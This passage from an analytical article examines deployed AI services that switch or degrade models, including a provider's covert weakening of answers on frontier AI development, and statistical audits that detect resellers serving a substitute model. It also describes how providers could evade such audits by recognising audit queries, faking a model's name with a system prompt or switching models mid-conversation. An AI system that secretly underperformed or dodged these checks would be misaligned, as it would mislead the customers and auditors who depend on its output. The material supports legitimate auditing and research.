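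The attack needs fewer queries when the answers are more accurate. If the service keeps its relative error below $\alpha$, the attack needs on the order of $k + \alpha^2k^2$ queries. For $k = 10{,}000$, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is about 25 million queries at 50% error, a million at 10% and 20,000 at 1%. The paper also proves that noise in the answers can help. Against a broad family of attacks, a service that knows the general statistics of the incoming queries can withstand about $\alpha^2k^2$ of them by adding as much noise as the permitted error allows.

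Noisy voting and linear sketches thus follow a similar rule. The query budget grows with the square of the number of models in voting, or the square of the sketch's size, and it shrinks as the answers become more accurate.

Only part of this has been proved for large neural networks. PATE's guarantee holds for any model, because it assumes that changing one record could change a vote in any way. But a developer that needs nearly all its data to train one good model cannot split that data among 1,000 models. The attack is proved to work only on linear sketches, and the paper lists trained predictors and nonlinear representations as open problems. Nobody has proved that an accurate neural network must reveal itself at this rate, or that it can withstand as many queries.

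## Hidden and announced model switching in deployed services

Most providers of large language models have no such proven limits, so they must judge how much a notice or a label would give away. Anthropic hid one of Claude Fable 5's several safeguards from customers and left the others visible. Within two days of the release, it agreed to make the hidden one visible too. OpenAI and DeepSeek have also switched customers between models, or planned to, with varying amounts of notice.

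### Visible and invisible safeguards in Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one new model in two forms, Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners and Claude Fable 5 for everyone else. Both have the same weights, but Fable 5 comes with classifiers, separate AI systems that check each request. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, the service fell back to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. In its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic promised to notify users of every fallback and said fallbacks occurred in under 5% of sessions.

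The announcement's section on safeguards left out one more measure, against requests for help with building frontier language models, the most capable kind. Anthropic described it in the model's system card, a 319-page report on safety and testing. The passage that Ready complained about gave examples of such requests, among them designing AI chips and building the systems that spread training over many computers. Fable 5 would not hand these requests to another model, and the user would see nothing. Instead, Anthropic would make the answers less effective, by methods such as these:

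- Prompt modification changes the text that reaches the model, for example by adding instructions to it.
- A steering vector is a list of numbers that the provider adds to the network's internal values while it runs, to push its answers in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of weights and leaves the rest of the network alone.

Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The share could be much larger for those customers. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organisations, and they sent an average amount of traffic, Anthropic would have weakened about 30% of their requests. AI developers probably send much more than average, which would lower that share. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an essay on the system card, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the original text, in which Anthropic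 also said it expected almost no effect on the model's behaviour apart from the intended one.

Fable 5 had one safeguard that rerouted requests with a notice and another that was hidden, involved no rerouting, and was described in the system card from the first day. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* confused the two, wrongly reporting that Fable 5 quietly rerouted researchers' requests to a lesser model and that the documentation did not disclose this. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, distinguished them correctly. The two estimates aren't directly comparable, because the 5% is a share of sessions, each of which can contain many requests, while the 0.03% is a share of traffic.

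### Why a model label would have missed it

A stamp naming the model, like the one in the cheque service, would have shown every fallback to Opus 4.8 but not the hidden measure. Fable 5 wrote the weakened answers itself, so their stamp would correctly have read "Claude Fable 5".

The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the first version of the safeguard as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". A label would reveal such a modification only if it covered the whole prediction pipeline, including any added instructions, steering and extra weights. Stronger checks could also miss it. An outside audit could correctly find that the named model had answered, and attestation (a signed statement by secure hardware of what it ran) would help only if the statement covered these additions.

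A hidden safeguard also has to avoid looking like a malfunction. Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and what Anthropic calls apparent distress in the model. The version Anthropic launched did not increase that distress, which may have been better for the model but did not help customers. Users can see that something is wrong when a model visibly breaks down, but the more smoothly this safeguard worked, the harder it was to tell a weakened answer from an ordinary mistake.

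### The argument for hiding a safeguard

Anthropic defended the measure most fully in the statement that withdrew it, which Willison (2026) quotes at length in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic argued that people can probe a visible safeguard, so making it robust enough takes time. An invisible one, it said, can have a narrower target, which let the company release the model quickly with very few false positives.

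The reasoning about probing is sound, though limited. Notices let senders learn which side of the classifier's boundary a request fell on, which is enough to search for the boundary, as it was with the lender's approvals and rejections. A provider that expects such searches has to set the boundary well away from the requests it wants to stop, so it also flags many harmless requests in between. If senders cannot tell whether the classifier flagged them, the provider can set the boundary closer to the requests it wants to stop.

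The value of having fewer false positives depends on how much harm each one does. Suppose a hidden filter weakens the answers to 300 of every million requests, in line with Anthropic's estimate. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that 30 of those 300 requests are harmless, and that a visible filter would have to flag 3,000 requests to stop the other 270. The visible filter then has 2,730 false positives, 91 times as many as the hidden one. But a customer switched to Opus 4.8 by mistake gets a labelled answer from a capable model and can complain, while a customer whose answer Anthropic weakened by mistake may spend a week building on it. If the second mistake does more than 91 times as much harm as the first, the hidden filter is worse even by the measure Anthropic used to defend it.

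Publishing the policy while hiding each use of it spread doubt far beyond the 0.03% of traffic affected. Once the system card had announced that some answers on AI development would be deliberately poor and unmarked, anyone who got a poor answer on the subject had reason to wonder whether it was deliberate, even if their answers were never weakened. Keeping the policy secret too would have prevented this doubt, but only until someone found out.

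The defence also depends on the people it was aimed at not noticing. A company that trains frontier models tests engineering advice before relying on it and has experts who can recognise good advice, while a student with one question has neither safeguard. The secrecy therefore probably worked best on users like the student, whom Anthropic had least reason to hinder.

Customers also cannot report an error that they cannot see. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after the launch and getting a fallback. By the time the article appeared, the question got a normal answer. The biology filter, which was visible from the start, presumably caused the fallback. If a hidden filter made a similar mistake, only Anthropic's own checks could catch it, so outsiders had no way to confirm that its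 false positives were few.

### Objections and reversal

Some critics objected mainly to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, wrote that a model that "gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me is categorically misaligned", according to Understanding AI. Others worried that academics could no longer benchmark the model properly.

Anthropic's own results show why benchmarks need visible switching. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. Anthropic reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's trials triggered a safeguard and continued on Opus 4.8, which scored 82.7% by itself, so readers know that the 84.3% belongs to a mixture of two models. If the safeguard had silently weakened Fable 5 instead, an outside tester would have mistaken the lower score for the model's own ability. The 20.9% is also far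 above the average of under 5% of sessions, so that average can be a poor guide to how often switching happens in a particular kind of work.

Other critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic was still using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. He thought this would advance the frontier and widen the imbalance of power. He proposed instead that the leading lab agree not to use its top model for frontier work and that everyone else have access to it (Fortune, 2026). Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, thought the policy supported the accusation that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who formerly co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, worried about its effect on medical research that involves AI development.

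Anthropic imposed the restriction because it might otherwise speed up developers whose models pose similar risks without similar safeguards, though it was unsure how severe that risk was. Its terms already banned using Claude to build competing models. It argued that an unenforced ban would favour whoever was most willing to break it. Mowshowitz accepted that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to restrict such use but called the concealment a serious mistake. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

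Anthropic gave up only the secrecy. On 10 June it apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" and announced that, starting that week, flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, like those about cybersecurity and biology. Customers whose software uses the model through the API would get a reason for each refusal. On 11 June Anthropic updated the system card and noted what it had replaced. The hidden safeguard was in service for about three days at most, because Anthropic suspended all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June. It later restored access. Howard's objection applies equally to the visible version, because it concerns who may use the model, not whether they get a notice.

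Anthropic told Goldman that, as a result, users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. It later reported progress on the other filters. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced in August that an update had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing. With the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, partly because it had decided to allow searches for software vulnerabilities.

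There is no such figure for the frontier development filter, but by September 2026 Anthropic's API documentation listed it among the filters with low volumes of false positives. This is Anthropic's own ranking and comes without numbers, but it suggests that a filter can be both visible and narrow after about three months of work. That fits the claim that robustness takes time, but it weakens the case for secrecy, because Anthropic could have released Fable 5 with a crude visible filter on frontier development and refined it later, as it did for biology.

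### What customers can now see

Anthropic's own apps now show a notice explaining each switch and a label naming the model that answered. The conversation stays on the fallback model until the user changes it back. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* adds that users can turn off automatic switching in the settings. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the request or choose a less capable model. This helps users who would rather have no answer than one from a model they did not pick.

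The notice does not always make the cause obvious. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web pages and stored memories, so a passage the user has never seen can trigger a fallback when they ask for a summary of a document.

The fallback model for a flagged request depends on the request's subject. As of November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, flagged cybersecurity requests in most of its apps go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests go to the newer Opus 5. Opus models also have their own safeguards. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that flagged requests to Opus 5.5 about biology and frontier development go to Opus 5, while no model answers attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning.

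Software that uses the API gets more detail, but nothing switches unless the developer has asked for it. By default, a flagged request returns a refusal and usually a category, such as "cyber" or "frontier_llm". The refusal counts technically as a successful response, so a company that monitors only for errors will not notice it. A developer can also name up to three fallback models in advance. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, in its June 2026 version, describes what the response then contains:

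- a field naming the model that produced the returned answer;
- a marker at each point where one model's output gives way to another's;
- a list of every attempt, with the model and the amount of text to bill for each.

The marker matters most when an answer arrives piece by piece. If a classifier stops Fable 5 partway through, the fallback model continues from the text already sent. Fable 5 is already listed as the model at the start of the message, so software that reads only that name will also credit Fable 5 with the part the fallback model wrote.

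After a fallback, the API stores which model served the conversation for about an hour, and can send later requests straight to that model without trying Fable 5 again. These turns carry no fallback marker because no model has declined anything. The field naming the model and the list of attempts are still correct, but a company that counts only markers will attribute these Opus answers to Fable 5.

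All these fields go to the developer. If the cheque-reading bank used such a service, the bank could see which model had answered, but the person who wrote the cheque would find out only if the bank told them.

### A price on each probe

Visible safeguards bring back the problem Anthropic had tried to avoid, because a prober can learn something from every notice. Anthropic has responded in part by charging for some refusals. In June 2026, a refusal that came before any output was free and did not count against a customer's rate limits. By September, Anthropic charged for these refusals when they concerned biology, frontier development or the extraction of the model's reasoning, with the stated purpose of disrupting "coordinated attacks on our safeguards". Cybersecurity refusals before any output remain free.

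Charging for requests can provide some of the protection that secrecy does. Hiding the outcome makes each probe less informative, so a prober has to send more of them, whereas charging makes each probe more expensive without changing how informative it is. If secrecy would have forced a prober to send three times as many requests, tripling the price of each request produces the same total bill. In general, a search that takes $n$ probes at a price of $c$ each is not worth making if $nc$ exceeds what the prober stands to gain.

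Secrecy leaves every customer unsure about their answers, even if a classifier never flagged their requests, whereas a charge applies only to flagged requests. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000, an honest customer pays $c$ for a refusal once in 1,000 requests, while a prober pays it on nearly every attempt. The gap between what the two pay narrows as false positives rise, which explains why Anthropic limits the charge to the categories where it finds the fewest false positives.

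The sums are small, though. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens of input (a token is a word or part of one). The example of a refused request in Anthropic's documentation is 412 tokens long, which would cost a third of a cent. Ten thousand probes of that length would cost about $33. If each had to include 100,000 tokens of documents, the total would be $8,000. That might deter a hobbyist running an automated search, but is unlikely to deter a company that hopes to save millions on developing a model. The copying campaigns that Anthropic reported were large enough to show that their organisers were willing to spend some money. Against them, a charge can only supplement robust classifiers and closing suspicious accounts.

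Because the provider charges for refusals, it also earns a little when it refuses a request by mistake. A customer with automatic switching pays for both the refused attempt and the fallback model's answer, minus a credit for text that the second model has to process again. If the provider published its false-positive rate for each category, customers could check that this income stays negligible.

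### Rerouting at OpenAI

OpenAI used a similar fallback for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity under its own risk framework. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, classifiers look for suspicious activity and route high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic, including some harmless work.

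At first, only the newest test version of OpenAI's command-line client notified users of rerouting, and OpenAI promised the same for its other clients "in the next few days". Until then, a programmer using one of those clients could get GPT-5.2's work while believing that GPT-5.3-Codex had done it. API request logs did record which model had responded, which was enough to reveal the switch. The model's name would not have revealed Anthropic's hidden measure, because that measure did not have a different model answer.

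Some of OpenAI's checks applied to whole accounts. Users who lost access to GPT-5.3-Codex could regain it by verifying their identity, and OpenAI planned to judge individual requests instead in most cases. A flag on an account can lower the quality of unrelated work for as long as it lasts, rather than affecting a single answer, so late notice does more harm.

OpenAI's ChatGPT also switches models for reasons unrelated to misuse. In March 2026, OpenAI replaced paying subscribers' list of model names with three modes: Instant, Thinking and Pro. According to TechRadar's French-language article *ChatGPT n’utilise pas une seule IA*, ChatGPT then chose the underlying model itself, partly by the difficulty of the question, to save time and computing costs. Reaching a usage limit could also trigger a switch. Users might never learn which model had answered, though a settings menu let them select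 older models and turn off automatic switching.

Anthropic's argument about probing does not support leaving answers unlabelled when a router switches models to save money. Attackers aren't trying to find the point at which such a router switches, so labelling each answer would do OpenAI little harm, as long as the labels stayed out of shared logs.

### A new model behind an old name at DeepSeek

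On 10 September 2026, DeepSeek (2026) released V4.1-Flash and retired two older models. Requests for the old models by name, such as "deepseek-v4-flash", would temporarily go to V4.1-Flash so that existing software kept working. DeepSeek also announced that from 14 September, every request for "deepseek-v4-pro", the more capable model of the older generation, would go to V4.1-Flash, at V4.1-Flash's lower price, until a new Pro model came out.

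Customers would ask for one model and get another, but DeepSeek announced this substitution in advance and also emailed its API customers. In the email, reposted by lionkor (2026) in *DeepSeek v4 Pro discontinuation (email)*, DeepSeek justified the change by citing tests in which V4.1-Flash had beaten V4 Pro on performance, cost and speed.

The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026) credits DeepSeek with giving notice and cutting the output price to about a third of V4 Pro's. It objects that a better average is little evidence of how the new model will perform on any one customer's task. One developer of education software reported having to repeat a content-safety review whenever the model changed, because each model follows safety instructions a little differently. Four days is not long for such a review. If DeepSeek had returned an error instead of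 redirecting requests, the software would have stopped working, but children would not have received answers from an unreviewed model.

Yotta Labs (2026), a computing vendor, reports that DeepSeek then reversed its decision on V4 Pro before the deadline. Articles from the day of the announcement, such as TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026), therefore describe a plan that DeepSeek did not carry out. The announced redirection of the older Flash names was separate from the Pro deadline.

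The table compares what each provider disclosed about these changes.

| Case | What the provider disclosed | To whom | When | Reason for the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5: cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, distillation | Each fallback and the model that answered | App users; API customers got a reason for each refusal | At each fallback, from 9 June 2026 | To prevent misuse and copying |
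| Fable 5: frontier development, first version | The policy, possible methods and estimated share of traffic, but not which answers it weakened | Readers of the system card | At launch, 9 June 2026 | To avoid speeding up other developers |
| Fable 5: frontier development, revised version | Each fallback and the model that answered | App users; API customers get a reason for each refusal | At each fallback; announced 10 June 2026 | To avoid speeding up other developers |
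| GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2 | Each rerouting and the model that responded | Users of the test command-line client, then of other clients; API customers through their logs | Immediately in the test client, later in the others | To limit misuse in cybersecurity |
| ChatGPT's three modes | The mode, but not always the model | Subscribers | As of March 2026 | To save time and computing cost |
| DeepSeek's older Flash names | The new model behind the old names | Readers of its public notice | 10 September 2026, the day of the release | To keep existing software working |
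| DeepSeek's V4 Pro name (plan dropped) | The replacement, date and price | API customers by email; readers of its public notice | 10 September 2026, four days ahead | To replace V4 Pro with a model that DeepSeek rated better and cheaper |

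## Testing from outside whether the named model answered

Everything in that table comes from the providers, and a customer who doubts it can usually check only the answers. Resellers give the most reason for doubt because they pass requests on to models they don't own, so they can bill for an expensive model, run a cheaper one and keep the difference. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 unofficial resellers in the code behind 187 research papers. They tested 24 endpoints with LLMmap, the eight-question fingerprinting method. An endpoint is one model offered by one provider, and 11 of the 24 did not match the model on sale. At two resellers, "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. On endpoints the researchers set up themselves, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of the honest ones and missed 5% of substitutions.

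A language model picks its words partly at random, so an auditor has to compare distributions of answers. Let $P_{\text{named}}(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the named model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $P_{\text{actual}}(y \mid x)$ the same for the endpoint. The audit tests the null hypothesis that, for every prompt,

$$P_{\text{actual}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{named}}(y \mid x).$$

An outside auditor sees only answers and, at some providers, the probabilities of individual tokens. A test's false-alarm rate is its chance of flagging an honest endpoint, and its power is its chance of flagging a real substitution. Auditors usually fix the false-alarm rate, often at 5%, and then try to maximize power. Passing proves little, because the test may have lacked power or the provider may change models the next day.

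### Asking the model its name

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked original and compressed versions of four open models who they were, 500 times each. The models named at most their family and developer, such as "Gemma" and "Google DeepMind", which would also be true of a smaller or compressed Gemma. When asked directly about their size or compression, they answered correctly less than 5% of the time.

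The researchers then added a system prompt, an instruction placed ahead of the user's text, telling three of the models that they were Llama. The models became much worse at identifying themselves, so a dishonest provider can fake a model's name with one sentence. But a wrong name doesn't prove dishonesty, because a model can also pick up another model's identity from earlier text in the conversation. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) studies this effect.

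### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed a test that needs only text:

1. Choose about 25 prompts, and collect about ten answers to each from a trusted copy of the model and ten from the endpoint.
2. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, count the positions at which both have the same token. Let $a$ be the average for two trusted answers, $b$ for two endpoint answers, and $c$ for one of each.
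3. Compute $a + b - 2c$, which is close to zero if both sets come from the same distribution.
4. Shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recompute. Flag the endpoint if the real value is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones.

For example, if $a$ is 12, $b$ is 14 and $c$ is 10, the result is 6, and the shuffles show whether chance could easily produce a 6. In simulations, the test had a median power of 77% against compressed models and models with hidden watermarks. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues used it on 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, at less than a dollar per audit. Eleven of them differed from the weights Meta had published. One company's version of a small Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

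Cai and colleagues tried the same test on a provider that mixes in answers from a compressed model. Compression, or quantisation, stores each weight with fewer bits, which saves memory and changes the answers only slightly. When 20% of the answers came from an 8-bit version of a large Llama model, the test flagged the provider about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag an honest one. They also trained classifiers on 10,000 answers from each version of several models. The classifiers distinguished original from compressed versions with 49% to 52% accuracy, no better than guessing, although similar classifiers had distinguished different models about 98% of the time.

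Short answers make the comparison cheaper. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ask an endpoint to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, because models differ in which options they choose most often. With five such questions and 250 requests, they achieved high detection rates across 240 pairings of a named model with a substitute, at an estimated cost of 0.3 to 4.8 cents per audit. In those tests, the substitute answered every request.

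### Benchmark scores and token probabilities

Another approach is to give the endpoint a standard exam and compare its score with the published one. This works if the substitute is much worse, but a close substitute can be hard to detect. Cai and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 78.2% on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, while its compressed 8-bit version scored 77.8%. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the compressed version scored higher, at 33.2% against 29.6%. A provider that does not disclose its temperature setting can also blame a poor score on randomness.

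The resellers' results show that fingerprints and benchmark scores can lead to different conclusions about a model. One reseller's "GPT-4o-mini" had the fingerprint of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The two models score within two points of each other on GPQA, but on competition mathematics GPT-4o-mini scores 14% and Qwen2.5-7B scores 3%. LLMmap correctly matched Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers tested, yet the model's accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% there and 84% at Google. That 47-point gap would matter more to a customer asking medical questions than the model's name. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues could not establish the cause of the gap.

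Token probabilities are stronger evidence. If an endpoint reports that it gave the word "Paris" a probability of 0.91, the auditor can run the same text through a trusted copy and see whether it gets the same number. The numbers differ a little between chips and software versions, and these differences can even change the text. In a test of 100 prompts, commercial endpoints never exactly reproduced a local copy's answers, even with randomness switched off so that a model always takes its most likely token. Many providers also withhold the probabilities. In March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned them for up to 20 candidate tokens, and Anthropic returned none. Cai and colleagues judged comparing probabilities to be the best of the software methods but still not accurate enough.

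### Scoring the text with a local copy

An auditor who has the named model's weights doesn't need the provider's probabilities, because the local copy can score any text the endpoint returns. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send 100 ordinary prompts to the endpoint once each and have the local copy answer each prompt 100 times. They score each answer by how far down the local copy's list of likely tokens its tokens fall, then rank the endpoint's answer among the local ones. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. The test's power, averaged over all shares of substituted answers from zero to 100%, was 39% to 64% against 4-bit versions of three small models and about 5% against 8-bit versions of two of them.

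Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, look for individual answers that the named model would be very unlikely to write. For the token at position $t$, let $s_t$ be its surprisal, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the local copy gives it. Let $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ be the mean and variance of the surprisal if the local copy were choosing the token itself. An answer's score is

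$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}},$$

which is near zero for a typical answer and large for one full of tokens the named model would rarely choose. The audit then has three steps:

1. Score all the answers at many temperatures and keep the temperature that brings their total score closest to zero. This absorbs changes that affect every answer alike, such as an undisclosed temperature.
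2. Count the answers that still score above 3.
3. Flag the endpoint if the count is higher than the named model would normally produce under any of 16 to 19 acceptable ways of serving it.

An audit of 200 requests cost at most 16 cents in fees plus two to eight minutes on a graphics processor.

### When only some requests go to another model

Suppose a provider sends a random 5% of requests to a cheaper model. The chance that 60 queries include at least one of its answers is $1 - 0.95^{60}$, or about 95%. If auditors could recognise such an answer on sight, 60 queries would nearly always be enough to detect the substitution.

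Suppose the auditor has a rule that marks half of the cheaper model's answers as odd, but also 2% of the named model's. Among 60 answers, an honest endpoint gives 1.2 odd ones on average and the dishonest one gives 2.6. To keep false alarms below 5%, the auditor must see at least four odd answers before raising an alarm, and the dishonest endpoint gives that many only 27% of the time. Catching it 90% of the time takes between 450 and 500 queries. If the named model never gave an odd answer, a single one would prove that another model had answered, and about 90 queries would be enough for the same 90% chance of catching it.

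*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) gives the general rule for how many queries an auditor needs to detect that a share $\varepsilon$ of requests goes to the other model. If the other model gives answers that the named model almost never gives, the number of queries needed grows as $1/\varepsilon$, so halving the share doubles it. If the two models' answers overlap heavily, the auditor has to detect a small shift in an average. After $n$ queries, the total shift is proportional to $n\varepsilon$, while chance variation grows as $\sqrt{n}$. The shift must exceed the chance variation to be detectable, so the number of queries needed grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, and halving the share quadruples it.

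The audit asks endpoints for random digits and strings, which models produce with characteristic biases. For a typical pair of clearly different models, ranking a dishonest endpoint above an honest one 95% of the time took about 64, 32, 16 and 8 queries when the substitute model answered 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of them, which fits the $1/\varepsilon$ rule. Flagging a single endpoint at a fixed false-alarm rate is harder. A practical version of the audit used 80 queries and detected a 30% share of substituted answers 85% of the time, with 1.7% false alarms. This result excludes 54 of the 272 pairings because their models were too hard to tell apart.

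The same counts give an estimate of the share. If a fraction $f$ of answers are odd, and the named and substitute models give odd answers at rates $\alpha$ and $q$, then

$$\hat{\varepsilon} = \frac{f - \alpha}{q - \alpha}.$$

In the example, 4.4% of the dishonest endpoint's answers are odd in the long run, so the estimated share of answers from the substitute is $(0.044 - 0.02)/(0.5 - 0.02)$, or 5%. An auditor who doesn't know the substitute, and therefore doesn't know $q$, can set $q$ to 1 to get a lower bound on that share.

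Accepting a higher false-alarm rate to save queries is a poor tradeoff. An honest provider that faces an independent audit every week at a 5% false-alarm rate has a 93% chance of being falsely accused at least once within a year.

The table shows how often Mei and colleagues' audit detected a provider that claimed to serve Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, but sent some requests to a different model. The audit used answers of up to 400 tokens, generated at the providers' default settings.

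| Model that answered some requests | 5% of requests, 200 queries | 10%, 200 queries | 25%, 200 queries | 10%, 400 queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a related model that uses only part of its network per token | 74% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 69% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Previous release, from another company | 19% | 69% | 98% | 93% |
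| Previous release, from its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |

The substitute in the last two rows is the same model, Qwen3.6-27B, hosted in two places. The audit usually detected one and almost never the other, and more queries did not help. How the provider runs the substitute can evidently matter as much as which model it is. With short answers, the audit detected a 10% share of the developer's version 42% of the time, so an auditor would benefit from trying both short and long answers.

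### Honest providers that look dishonest

Providers choose their own temperature, system prompts, compression and hardware, often without saying so, and each choice changes the distribution of answers. Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared companies that served the same open model and could tell them apart in 14 of 15 pairs, which they attribute to differences in compression and low-level software. Trivial differences can matter too, as when one endpoint for a Mistral model left out the space at the start of each answer. The position-by-position comparison flagged the endpoint every time until Zhu, Ye and colleagues put the space back.

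System prompts cause the most trouble for these tests. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added system prompts to five otherwise unchanged models. Gao and colleagues' test wrongly reported a substitution 67% of the time, Zhu, Ye and colleagues' test 53%, and the *AgentProv* test 7%. The *AgentProv* test offers the model several tools that would do the same job, such as calendar tools from different companies, and records which it picks. The provider's instructions affect this choice less than they affect the wording of an answer. The test told apart all 630 pairs of different models, but it works only on services that let a model call tools.

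The usual remedy is to widen the null hypothesis. The auditor lists the acceptable ways to serve the model and flags only an endpoint that fits none of them. Mei and colleagues' list includes penalties for repeating words, because providers use them. Without those entries, their audit flagged the model developer's own endpoint 27% of the time on short answers, and with them at most 3.5%. Across 26 apparently honest endpoints, no false-alarm rate was above 7%. (An endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt was still flagged in 79% to 99% of audits.)

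A longer list of settings reduces a test's power, because a substitute is more likely to resemble one of them. When Mei and colleagues calibrated the two older tests against the same list, neither ever detected a substitute that answered 10% of 200 requests.

Someone also has to decide which ways of serving a model count as honest. Mei and colleagues accept 8-bit weights, while Cai and colleagues count them as a substitution. The answer depends on what the provider promised, so statistics can't settle it. A provider that published its temperature and level of compression would reveal little, and its auditors would have fewer honest configurations to consider.

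### Providers that recognise an audit

A dishonest provider can send suspected audit queries to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. Benchmarks are the easiest to evade this way, because their questions are public. Fifty requests to pick a colour are not hard to spot either, and Miao and colleagues acknowledge that a reseller could treat them specially. If the provider substitutes the cheaper model on 10% of ordinary requests but recognises 80% of audit queries, only 2% of the audit queries are substituted. Where the number of queries needed grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, with $\varepsilon$ the substituted share, the auditor then needs 25 times as many.

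The tests by Zhu, Ye and colleagues and by Mei and colleagues are harder to recognise because they send ordinary-looking prompts once each. But Zhu, Ye and colleagues did not test their method against a provider that knows how it works. Such a provider could reserve the genuine model for prompts that would expose the substitute. *Contagious Fingerprints* describes another trick, in which a reseller starts a conversation on the genuine model and later switches to a substitute, leaving the genuine model's text in the history.

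### A mark in the reasoning summary

A cooperating provider can make its model easier to recognise. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) use the short summary of its reasoning that a model may show beside its answer. Before the service opens, a trusted auditor uses a secret key to choose about 30% of the vocabulary for each model, with limited overlap between models. The auditor also trains a small set of extra weights that makes the model favour its own list when it writes summaries. Later, the auditor counts the listed tokens in a summary and flags the summary if it contains too few for the named model.

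The method caught on average 99.9% of substituted summaries on mathematics problems, 97.5% on general questions and 100% on programming tasks, with false alarms held at 1%. The tests used four small models, and half of the summaries came from a substitute. Each summary is strong evidence on its own, so a low share of substitutes makes detection much less difficult here than it would if the evidence had to be pooled. If 5% of 1,000 general answers came from a substitute, the auditor would expect to catch about 49 of the 50 and wrongly flag about ten honest ones.

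The mark is easier to remove or forge than these figures indicate. Translating and rewriting the mathematics summaries lowered average detection to 79%. In the worst case, a substitute trained to imitate marked summaries passed as the named model 63% of the time. The mark also identifies only the model that wrote the summary, so a provider could have the named model write a brief summary and a cheaper model write the answer, which is the part the customer uses.

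### No named model, nothing to test

All of these tests need a named model and a trusted source of its answers. For an open model, the auditor can run the published weights. For a closed one, Wang, Zhao and colleagues suggest using the developer's official service as the reference. That works for checking a reseller but not the developer, because the developer's service would be compared with itself. Ordinary customers couldn't have used these tests to detect Anthropic's hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5, because they had no unweakened Fable 5 to compare with. A partner with access to Mythos 5, which has the same weights, might have detected it, but only with prompts about frontier development.

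If the provider promises only "our service", a mode such as ChatGPT's "Thinking", or a random draw from an undisclosed pool, no distribution of answers would break the promise. An auditor can still learn that the service has changed by comparing its answers with last month's, as Gao and colleagues suggest. But the change breaks no promise unless the provider said it would keep the service the same.

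An auditor can check that a service uses its models as promised without knowing which model answered each query. Suppose the cheque-reading service publishes its three networks and promises to choose among them at random, using each for a third of queries. An auditor with copies can calculate that the service should correctly read about 25% of the scans altered to fool the perceptron. If the provider secretly ran only the perceptron, the figure would be 2%, and a few dozen scans would be enough to detect the difference.

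### Whether auditors need richer outputs

Token probabilities help people copy a model as well as audit it. Cai and colleagues report that researchers reconstructed a model's full output scores by using an API setting that shifts these probabilities, and that several large providers then removed or restricted the setting.

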